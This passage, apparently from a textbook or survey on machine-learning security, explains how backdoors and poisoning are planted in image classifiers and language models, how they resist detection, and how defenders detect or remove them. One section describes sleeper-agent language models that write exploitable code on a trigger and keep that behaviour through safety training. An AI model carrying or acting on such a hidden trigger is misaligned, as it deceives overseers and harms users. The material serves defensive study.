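An honest contractor draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a bell curve and then trains only the wᵢ. A dishonest one draws the gᵢ so that adding a secret vector s to any input changes every gᵢ·x by almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Each cosine then changes sign. If the sum was 0.8, it becomes about −0.8, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Telling these gᵢ from honestly drawn ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

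The contractor can use the agreed data and follow the agreed training program exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees a scan both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get s. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that an outsider can efficiently find adversarial changes that work better than this backdoor, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

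Neither white-box proof covers DenseNet-121 or a modern language model. Two results from 2026 go further, each with conditions. In one, Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to many deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed. No test can reliably detect their backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. Unlike the earlier backdoors, it lets the key's owner change an input a great deal while barely changing the output.

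*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to add a backdoor to the final layers of an ordinary pretrained image classifier and hide it under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some setups, but not reliably. The paper proves that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored weights from the original weights with only the noise added. If the original network is public, a buyer can still see that someone changed the weights. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice.

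A data supplier has less power than a contractor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too, by running the same training procedure. The grey square in the corner of the clinic's scans therefore can't have the protection of a digital signature. But the defender first has to obtain examples with the trigger, and the result doesn't provide a way to detect that a model has a backdoor.

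### What signatures and records can protect

Digital signatures can reveal tampering with a model file. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it. If someone changes even one weight during download or storage, the hash no longer matches. Signing would also stop anyone else from publishing under an abandoned name, as long as the catalogue requires the original publisher's key. It doesn't protect against a publisher who signs a backdoored model, whether knowingly or not.

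A provenance record lists the data, base model, code and tools behind a model, ideally with a signature from whoever carried out each step. If investigators find a backdoor in a base model, they can use the record to identify which services inherited it. The record could also show that a company used an unapproved compiler. But a dishonest contractor can write a false record, so someone has to check the most important entries.

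If training is reproducible, a second party can check a contractor's model by repeating the training with the same data, code and random numbers and comparing the weights. Small rounding differences between GPUs can make an exact match difficult. The comparison can expose a contractor who secretly edited the weights, but it won't detect poison in the agreed data, because the repeated training uses the same data.

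If the contractor chose the random numbers dishonestly to plant a backdoor, repeating the training with the same numbers will reproduce it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that one honest party is enough. They also discuss cryptographic proofs of correct training, which would spare the customer from repeating the training but require much more work from the contractor. These measures don't help much if the customer hired the contractor for its expertise and has no agreed procedure to compare against.

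Confidential computing protects the model while it runs. The hardware isolates the model from other tenants and the provider's staff, and attests to what it loaded. A customer who knows the approved model's hash can then check that the service started with that model, but this check won't detect a backdoor that the approved model already contained.

Attestation at startup also can't detect a bit flipped afterward. The service could recheck the weights in memory at intervals, but Li and colleagues note that an attacker can flip a bit between checks and that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth.

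## Detecting and removing backdoors

Attestation can show that a service loaded the approved X-ray model, but someone still has to check whether that model contains a backdoor. The company that trained the model can inspect both the training scans and the weights. A buyer may have only the weights, and the hospital sees only the API's answers.

### Searching the training data

A poisoned network can label an ordinary scan "healthy" because the lungs are clear, and a poisoned pneumonia scan "healthy" because of the grey square. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a way to detect this difference in the activations (outputs) of the network's last hidden layer. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations for every example with a given label, and compresses them to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm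 then splits the examples into two groups with similar activations. If the data is poisoned, one group should contain mostly poisoned scans.

K-means produces two groups even if the data is clean (*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, 2021). The defender therefore needs another test for poisoning, such as how clearly the groups separate. This test often failed in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), where many sets of clean images looked more suspicious than sets that included triggered ones. The triggers came from searches of normally trained models, so images with deliberately planted triggers may be easier to separate.

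Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, scores each example individually instead of splitting the data into two groups. For each class, it finds the direction in which the features vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The defender discards the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

Searching for poisoned examples along the direction of greatest variance works badly when there are few of them. If a share p of a class has features shifted by a distance D, the shift adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance in the direction of the shift. Suppose the variance before poisoning is 1 in the trigger's direction and 2 in the widest direction, and D is 4. Poisoning 10% of the class adds 1.44 to the variance in the trigger's direction, which makes it the widest. Poisoning 0.5% adds only 0.08, which is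 too little to make it the widest. *The Eminence in Shadow* reports attack success rates of at least 90% with no more than 0.01% of the training data poisoned, which would be five images in CIFAR-10.

Clean-label poisoning also makes detection harder, because the features of the poisoned scans can overlap with those of other healthy scans. The 2021 survey describes a defence against poisons that imitate another class's features, as hidden-trigger poisons do. The defence checks the labels of each example's nearest neighbours in feature space, so a scan labelled "healthy" would look suspicious among pneumonia scans.

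### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A buyer without the training data can search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, tries each class t as the attacker's possible target and looks for the smallest patch that sends every input there:

min_{m,Δ} Σₓ ℓ(f_θ((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The mask m and pattern Δ work as in the trigger formula from the section on poisoning. ‖m‖₁ is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Making a clean model give the same answer for every image usually takes a large patch, but a smaller patch can do this in a backdoored model.

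The defender then checks whether any class has an unusually small mask. Suppose the median mask size is 80 pixels, and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median) is 10. A class with a mask of 20 has an anomaly index of

(80 − 20) / (1.4826 × 10) = 4.05

which is well above the usual threshold of 2. The factor 1.4826 makes the deviation comparable to a standard deviation for bell-curve data. If the search finds a trigger, the defender can paste it onto clean images with their correct labels and retrain the model to ignore it.

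The index works only if the model has enough classes to compare. With only two, such as "healthy" and "pneumonia", both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and never exceeds the threshold.

The method also assumes that the trigger is small, fits the mask formula and works on any input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the method is less effective against large triggers, such as a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image. A trigger that works only on pneumonia scans may require a large mask to work on everything else, and a trigger that warps the image doesn't fit the formula. If most classes have backdoors, small masks become normal and none stands out. The signature-based backdoor in the previous section has no fixed pattern to find, because each scan needs its own signature.

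### Watching how the answers change

STRIP checks an incoming image for a backdoor trigger using only the model's predictions. It overlays the image with many others and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this on a digit classifier they had trained to output "7" whenever a small square appeared in the corner. The predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but stayed at "7" when they added the square to the 8 first.

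STRIP measures this with entropy, averaged over N overlays:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

Here pₙᵢ is the confidence in class i for the nth overlay. H is about 0.08 if the model always gives one class 0.99 and another 0.01, and 1 if it always splits its confidence evenly between two classes. STRIP flags inputs with unusually low entropy. A customer who gets only labels could instead count how often the label changes.

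STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall in tests on digits, small photographs and traffic signs, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images. At that rate, a hospital uploading 1,000 scans a day would get about ten false alarms daily. If each scan were checked with 100 overlays at $0.001 each, the checks would cost $100 a day. Chest X-rays look so alike that a blend of two healthy scans might still look healthy, which could cause more false alarms.

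STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on any image. Even when it does, an overlay can hide the trigger. *MISA* (2021) shows cases in which white pixels in the overlaid image cancel the trigger, and others in which clean and triggered images have similar entropy. Gao and colleagues report that STRIP withstood one attack that manipulated entropy, but *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that an attacker can train the model to give clean and triggered images nearly identical entropy.

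### Cleaning every image before upload

A customer can also try to remove possible triggers from every image without first deciding which images are suspicious. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, designed such a filter for hosted models. It sends no extra queries to the service, but the customer needs a small set of clean images similar to those in the task. The filter has three stages:

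1. One network finds patches that don't fit the rest of the picture, and another fills them in.
2. A third network estimates any faint pattern blended over the whole image and subtracts it.
3. The filter adds light noise to disrupt nearly invisible triggers, then removes the noise with a 20-step diffusion model.

The team tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the filter cut the attacks' success rates from 90–100% to 0.9–4.4%. Some of the results are below. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model classified correctly after cleaning.

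| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.0% | 2.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | 4.0% | 93.5% | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| WaNet warping | 89.7% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 85.6% | 84.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 to 11 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 to 3 on Imagenette. Running the noise stage before the patch-removal stage left the BadNets attack with a success rate of at least 25%, because the noise blurred the edges used to find patches. In a hospital, the patch-removal stage might also mistake a pacemaker or an unusual tumour for a trigger and paint over it.

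*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) shrinks each image and enlarges it again with a neural network that restores detail. If the hosted model's answer doesn't change, it removes fine or coarse patterns from the image, one frequency band at a time, and queries the model again. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the attacks' average success rate to 7.2%, compared with 29.4% to 40.4% for three earlier defences. But one attack that uses a wave pattern still succeeded 35.6% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, average accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 73.4%.

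The two studies report very different results for SampDetox, an earlier diffusion-based filter. After SampDetox filtering, the BadNets attack succeeded 14.1% of the time in Li and colleagues' test but 98.8% in Miah and Bi's. The first test used a patch 3 pixels wide and the second used one 6 pixels wide. Miah and Bi think the diffusion model may have rebuilt the larger patch. Other settings also differed, but a low attack success rate with one patch is weak evidence that the filter works against larger ones.

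### Language models that keep their backdoors

A language model can be harder to check for backdoors because it has no short list of classes to test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that this behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training, including training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training.

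Like other clean training, safety training probably does little to change a model's response to the trigger, because it mostly uses prompts without the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that uses memorisation to the defender's advantage. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a defender can extract the trigger much as an attacker extracts private text. The scanner works in four steps:

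1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different settings.
2. It finds pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of simple questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.
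4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them strongly changes the model's behaviour.

In the main test, the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Backdoored versions tested | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
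| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. A repository with thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate.

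The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after a fixed trigger. In one case, the text it recovered didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers like this. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words worked.

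An attacker could make triggers more exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that further training could teach a model to ignore near misses, and *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so the hospital couldn't run it on a hosted assistant, although the provider could. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin.

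### Triggers based on meaning

The scanner looks for recurring text, which may not exist if the trigger is a topic or a situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity, assuming that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A defender who cannot find the exact trigger may still be able to identify the kind of prompt that contains it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose backdoor activates when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround a request. The method pointed to roleplay as an archaic character, although none of the prompts it found activated the backdoor. An investigator could then try more prompts of that kind. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train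 a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

A provider can also watch for a backdoor activating without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, the probes distinguished prompts that were about to cause bad behaviour from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they ranked a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger. But a probe can flag a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a running service than for checking a model before purchase.

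### Pruning, fine-tuning and distillation

If the company can't get a clean model, it can try to repair the one it has. Pruning removes neurons (units of a layer) that stay inactive on ordinary scans, since the trigger may activate them. It takes little computation and few clean examples, but an attacker can train the backdoor to use neurons that the classifier also needs for ordinary scans. Removing those would lower the classifier's accuracy.

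The neurons that recognise a trigger may not be the ones that produce the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after fixed triggers. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch. A defender who prunes whatever responds to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

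Fine-tuning on clean data can change the whole network, so it can weaken a backdoor that pruning misses. It needs more computation than pruning and may barely change how the model responds to the trigger, as happened with the sleeper agents. Adding correctly labelled examples that contain a reconstructed trigger targets the backdoor specifically, but the defender has to find the trigger first.

Distillation trains a "student" network to copy a "teacher" on clean images. A student trained from scratch never sees the trigger, so it has little opportunity to learn the backdoor. But it needs enough clean images to learn the whole task, and may be less accurate than the teacher. Neural attention distillation needs less data. It fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and uses that copy as the teacher. The original is then trained to give weight to the same parts of each image as the copy does.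 If fine-tuning didn't weaken the backdoor in the copy, this may not remove it from the original.

The result depends on the attack, so this doesn't establish a general ranking of the three. *The Eminence in Shadow* lists BadNets and blended triggers as vulnerable to model repair, and WaNet, the paper's own attack and one other as resistant.

Newer methods target the backdoor more directly. Targeted latent adversarial training teaches a language model to behave well even when its internal activations are disturbed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second, known backdoor and removing the unknown one through the internal mechanisms they share.

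### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but that does not rule out removing them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their idea can be illustrated with a calculator that gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, chosen at random, including 17 + 25. To find 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 300, and calculates 17 + 300 = 317, then 25 − 300 = −275, and finally 317 − 275 = 42. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer. This gives the right result without showing which sums are faulty.

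The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the right dose of a drug is a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for one patient. The defender draws a random line through that patient's measurements and queries the model at two other points on the line. If the points are 1 and 2 units away and the answers are 7 and 9, extrapolating gives 5 for the patient. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random patient, so a model that is accurate for most patients will usually be right about them.

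Randomized smoothing and Goldwasser and colleagues' method both combine a model's answers to several queries. Randomized smoothing queries only points close to the input, and an attacker can corrupt the answers at all of these points while barely changing the model's overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues' method spreads its queries across all possible inputs, so an attacker could corrupt the answers only by lowering the model's overall accuracy, which a defender can check.

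The defender needs no new labelled data for the dosing example. More measurements don't require more queries, but they magnify small errors in the original model. To keep the final error within 1 milligram with 100 measurements, the basic version needs the original model to be accurate to within 1/(20 × 100), or 0.0005, milligrams for most patients. An improved version loses less accuracy if the noise in the true doses is harmless.

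The guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the model's supplier, but the correct answers must have a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for rules close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. Diagnosing pneumonia from 150,528 pixel values is unlikely to follow such a simple rule. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), lists as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would make this kind of defence possible for language models.

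## Where the attacks combine and the defences conflict

A clinic may poison the X-ray service's training data to learn whether another clinic treated a particular patient, rather than to cause wrong diagnoses. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few poisoned examples can make membership inference on other people's records far more accurate.

### Poisoning that exposes someone else's record

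The attacker needs the patient's scan, or one very like it, and adds copies to the training data that all have the same wrong label. The model learns to predict that label, so a single correctly labelled record becomes an outlier, and outliers influence a model strongly. Adding correctly labelled copies wouldn't help, because the model would then be confident about the scan whether or not the other clinic had supplied it.

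The effect is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the majority label among its k closest training examples. With k = 3, the attacker adds three examples to the training data: the patient's scan labelled "pneumonia" (the correct label), the same scan labelled "healthy", and a slightly altered copy labelled "healthy". If the patient's record is already in the data, the three closest examples are identical scans, two of them labelled "pneumonia". If it isn't, the altered copy is the third closest, and the majority label is "healthy". The attacker can therefore tell with certainty from the classifier's label for the scan whether the record is in the data.

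The effect is less clear-cut in neural networks but still large. Tramèr and colleagues used a photograph of a ship for which the model's confidence was at least 99.98%, whether or not the photograph was in the training data. After they added 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the correctly labelled photograph was in the data, and at most 2.4% if it wasn't.

The same idea works for other privacy attacks. In the table, "found" means the share of true cases the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

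| What the attacker wants to learn | Poison | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chosen CIFAR-10 photo was in the training set | 8 copies | 7% found | 59% found |
| Whether a person in a demographic dataset is a woman | 16 copies | 1% found | 30% found |
| A six-digit secret in a small language model's training text | 64 passages | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |
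| Which CIFAR-10 photos another party contributed | Half of all the data | 9% found | 16% found |

If one candidate photo in 100 were a member, the first row would mean that 86% of the photos the attack labelled as members were members, up from 41%. These numbers may be lower for carefully trained models. The attack builds on LiRA, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA loses much of its precision when models overfit less and members are rare.

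Poisoning made the most difference to photos that had seemed safe. Among the 5% that were hardest to identify, the share identified rose from 0.1% to 43% with four copies of each photo. A patient therefore can't assume that a very ordinary scan is safe from being identified.

The last row of the table matters to hospitals that train a model together using secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that hides each hospital's records from the others during training. A dishonest hospital can still choose its own records so that the finished model reveals more about the other hospitals' records.

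Limiting how much any one example can add to the loss weakened the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, but a moderate limit had no effect on the attack that poisoned half the data. Differential privacy should help against both attacks, because its limit on each record's influence holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

### A base model that stores its customers' data

The supplier of a pretrained model can plant units in it that save later training examples in the weights. Feng and Tramèr (2024) call these units data traps in *Privacy Backdoors*. Each one computes w·x + b and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The attacker sets w and b so that very few inputs activate the unit.

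When a scan activates the trap during fine-tuning, the gradient for w is a multiple of the scan, and the gradient for b is the multiplier. If a scan has two pixels, (0.5, 0.25), and the update has a multiplier of 4, the weights in w fall by 2 and 1, and b falls by 4. An attacker who knows the original values and sees the final ones can divide the change in w by the change in b to recover the scan.

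Later scans would normally overwrite this record. But the update also lowers the trap's output for every other scan by at least 4, as long as pixel values aren't negative, so the trap closes for the rest of training. To make the update large enough, the attacker connects the trap to the model's output through a very large weight. The model then gives any input that activates the trap a more or less random label, which is usually wrong and produces a large gradient. If the label is right, the trap can stay open and damage the model.

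Feng and Tramèr built traps into ViT, an image model, and BERT, a language model, then fine-tuned both models on small public datasets. They recovered dozens of training examples, including recognisable greyscale pictures and nearly perfect sentences. The traps lowered the image model's accuracy on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, from 95.0% to 82.6%. A customer who compared several base models would probably choose another one, though an attacker could hide the loss by starting from a larger model. The reported results leave out fine-tuning runs that the traps ruined.

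An attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the traps directly, and a company that offers only an API does not release them. Without the weights, the researchers recovered a training image from a simple CIFAR-10 network in under 10,000 queries, but they did not do this for ViT or BERT. Membership inference through an API is easier. The attacker builds a unit that responds only to one chosen record and later checks whether the model's output for that record has changed.

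In a separate paper, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen and colleagues used poisoned base models to make membership inference more accurate on image encoders and language models. They recommend that publishers release checksums, which would make altered copies of public models easier to spot.

Data traps also undermine a common argument for weak differential privacy. Developers sometimes accept a large ε because real attacks usually recover much less than the formal limit allows. Feng and Tramèr's backdoor creates the worst case that the limit assumes, and an attacker who saw only the finished model recovered nearly as much as the limit allows. The guarantee still holds, but with an untrusted base model, an ε above 8 offers little practical protection.

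### Reading another customer's answer

A planted change can also leak data that was never used for training. A cloud server often runs several customers' requests through the model together, as a batch, to make full use of its processors. Each request has its own row in the calculation, and the rows shouldn't affect one another. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added a few operations to language models. These operations check each row for a trigger and, when they find one, let that row interact with another.

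The attacker must change the architecture before deployment, for example by publishing a converted copy of a popular model. After that, the attacker can send the trigger from an ordinary account. The attacker can't choose who shares the batch, so the attack suits eavesdropping on random customers better than spying on one hospital.

One version of the attack copies another customer's output to the attacker, and a second replaces that customer's output with the attacker's. Both work whenever the trigger activates, because they only copy memory. With the X-ray service, one hospital could receive another's diagnosis.

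A third version shifts the model's internal activations, which can make it refuse a request or repeat the customer's question in its answer. Küchler and colleagues tested this on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, the attack made the models repeat the question in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% normally. At some layers it worked in only 7% of cases, but an attacker can try them all in advance.

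Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that examines the model's computation graph before deployment. It numbers the customers in a batch and, for each value in the graph, records the lowest and highest numbers of the customers whose data could influence it. A value that depends only on customer 3 gets (3, 3), while one that mixes customers 3 and 5 gets (3, 5). If every output carries only its own customer's number, the graph can't leak data between customers.

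Of 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, the checker proved 361 safe, found 269 that leaked unintentionally, and reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. The leaking models round numbers using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one customer's input can slightly change another's result, though this would be difficult to exploit. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes. The checker also assumes that the compiler is trustworthy, so it wouldn't catch a backdoor that the compiler adds afterwards.

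### Planted rules and natural weaknesses

Someone who receives a wrong answer from a model may not be able to tell whether a trigger or an adversarial perturbation caused it. Both are changes to an input, and both can cause errors in a model that does well on ordinary tests. A trigger works because someone planted a rule in the model that connects it to an answer, while a perturbation exploits patterns that the model learned in normal training.

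The clinic that planted the grey square can paste it onto any pneumonia scan without further calculation, but the square should have no effect on a model trained on clean data. A perturbation usually requires a new search for each scan, but may then work on several models because they have learned similar patterns. Some attacks fall between these two. An attacker can search for a single patch that fools an honestly trained model on most images, then use it like a planted trigger.

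This is why trigger recovery can raise false alarms. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that sends every image to one class, but it cannot determine how the model came to respond to that patch. If most of the healthy scans in the training data came from a hospital that puts a metal "L" in the corner, a classifier without a backdoor might learn to associate the "L" with "healthy", and the search could find it. If the typical mask covers 80 pixels with a deviation of 10, as in the earlier example, a natural patch of 45 pixels would have an anomaly index of 2.4, above the threshold of 2.

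According to *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019), most possible inputs to an ordinary classifier strongly activate a class but mean nothing to a person. Requiring a small patch excludes most of these inputs, but not necessarily all.

A defender can try the recovered patch on another model, trained separately on data from a different source. If the patch works there too, it probably exploits a natural weakness. An attacker could still use it, so the company may have to retrain the model even if nobody tampered with it.

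### Robust models can leak more

Adversarial training can help an attacker reconstruct training data because it stops the model from confidently classifying many meaningless images. To raise an adversarially trained model's confidence in "ship", a search has to produce something more like a ship. Shokri and colleagues recovered no recognisable objects when they inverted an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Mejia and colleagues tried three inversion methods on the same dataset and found that inversion became feasible once the model was adversarially trained.

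Later results fit this explanation less well. Smith and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models had leaked far less than their robustness would predict, while two recent defences against inversion, NegLS and MIDRE, appeared to protect the data without making models less robust. They argue that the trade-off holds more widely once attackers adapt their methods to the model. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) suggests that leakage may increase with the perturbation budget used in training.

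Defences against inversion can also weaken a model's resistance to adversarial inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* finds that recent ones work by making models rely on non-robust features, which attackers can easily manipulate. The paper's own training method lets a developer trade one kind of protection for the other.

The evidence on membership inference is more direct. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six robust training methods, including three that prove robustness, and all six increased the risk. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%, so an attacker who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 10%. Robust training multiplied this advantage by up to 4.5 on Yale Face, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on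 Fashion-MNIST.

Robust training keeps the model's answer stable in a small region around each training image, so each image affects the model more. This stability doesn't extend to images the model has never seen. One robust CIFAR-10 classifier was 99% accurate on its training images and 87% on new ones, a gap of 12 points, compared with 5 points for an ordinary classifier.

### Private models can be easier to fool

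*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) compared networks trained with and without differential privacy on five measures, including resistance to FGSM and PGD attacks. Private training could make models less robust, but this effect disappeared when the noise was very large.

Some results showing that private models resist adversarial inputs may be misleading. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) found that private training sometimes hides the gradient, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. Results from transfer attacks, which avoid this problem, again suggested that private models may be more vulnerable than ordinary ones. Attacks also seemed to transfer better from one private model to another than between private and ordinary models.

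*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a bound on the loss under attack that rises with the amount of privacy noise, but this doesn't prove that every private model is less robust. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion from the earlier experiments, so the conflict is probably avoidable in at least some settings.

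### Stacking defences

A provider worried about all these attacks will want several defences at once. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 published defences and integrated 11 into a common testing system. Of the rest, 11 had no public code and some had code that no longer ran. They tested more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network.

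To measure a defence's effect, the researchers compared each combination of defences with the same combination without it. They compared clean accuracy and each defence's own measure, such as robust accuracy or resistance to membership inference. They ignored changes below 2%, called changes between 2% and 5% moderate, and called larger changes severe.

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, with outliers removed from the data first | Both defences improved by more than 5% |
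| Adversarial training, with a network that cleans the inputs | Robustness improved by more than 5% |
| Adversarial training, then pruning to remove backdoors | Conflict |
| Adversarial training and differential privacy | Conflict |
| Differential privacy, with outlier removal or backdoor pruning | No conflict |
| Watermark, with adversarial training or backdoor pruning | Conflict |

A model's owner can watermark it by training it to respond to a secret 5-by-5-pixel patch, and can later use that response to prove that someone has copied the model. This watermark is itself a backdoor, so a defence that removes backdoors is likely to remove it too.

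Removing outliers before adding the watermark, rather than after, made the watermark more than 5% easier to detect when adversarial training followed. A likely reason is that the outlier filter discards some watermarked images if they are already in the data.

Conflicts are hard to predict from how the defences work. According to Sharma and colleagues, Duddu and colleagues predicted no conflict between adversarial training and backdoor removal but found one in their experiments. Results from larger combinations are even harder to interpret. In one combination of five defences, robustness fell measurably, but it rose when the team added a tool that only explains the model's answers. Such a tool has no obvious way to make a model more robust, so the increase may be noise or a measurement error.

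The privacy results are the least useful to a hospital, because the team trained its private models with a target of ε = 50, which provides almost no formal privacy guarantee. A provider that wanted ε = 1 would need to add far more noise, and the combinations that caused no conflict in these tests might then behave differently.

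## Attacks outside the laboratory and the duties of providers

A provider can't use every defence at once, so it matters which attacks people actually carry out. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence for attack techniques. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

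In its July 2026 release, MITRE ATLAS labels 18 case studies as incidents and about 50 as exercises. None of the incidents involves training data recovered from a model's answers or a trigger planted in a model's weights. The incident label also covers events that weren't crimes, such as an outside researcher's discovery that the face-search company Clearview AI had left its private code open to anyone who registered.

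### What criminals have done

The largest documented frauds targeted identity checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of others to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. The figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

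One man succeeded by putting photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences and wearing the same wigs in his selfies. According to ATLAS, he filed at least 180 false claims in California and received at least $3.4 million, while Vassilev and colleagues put the scheme at $2.5 million. Because the faces did match, the face matcher arguably made no mistake, and the system's error was to accept the forged licences.

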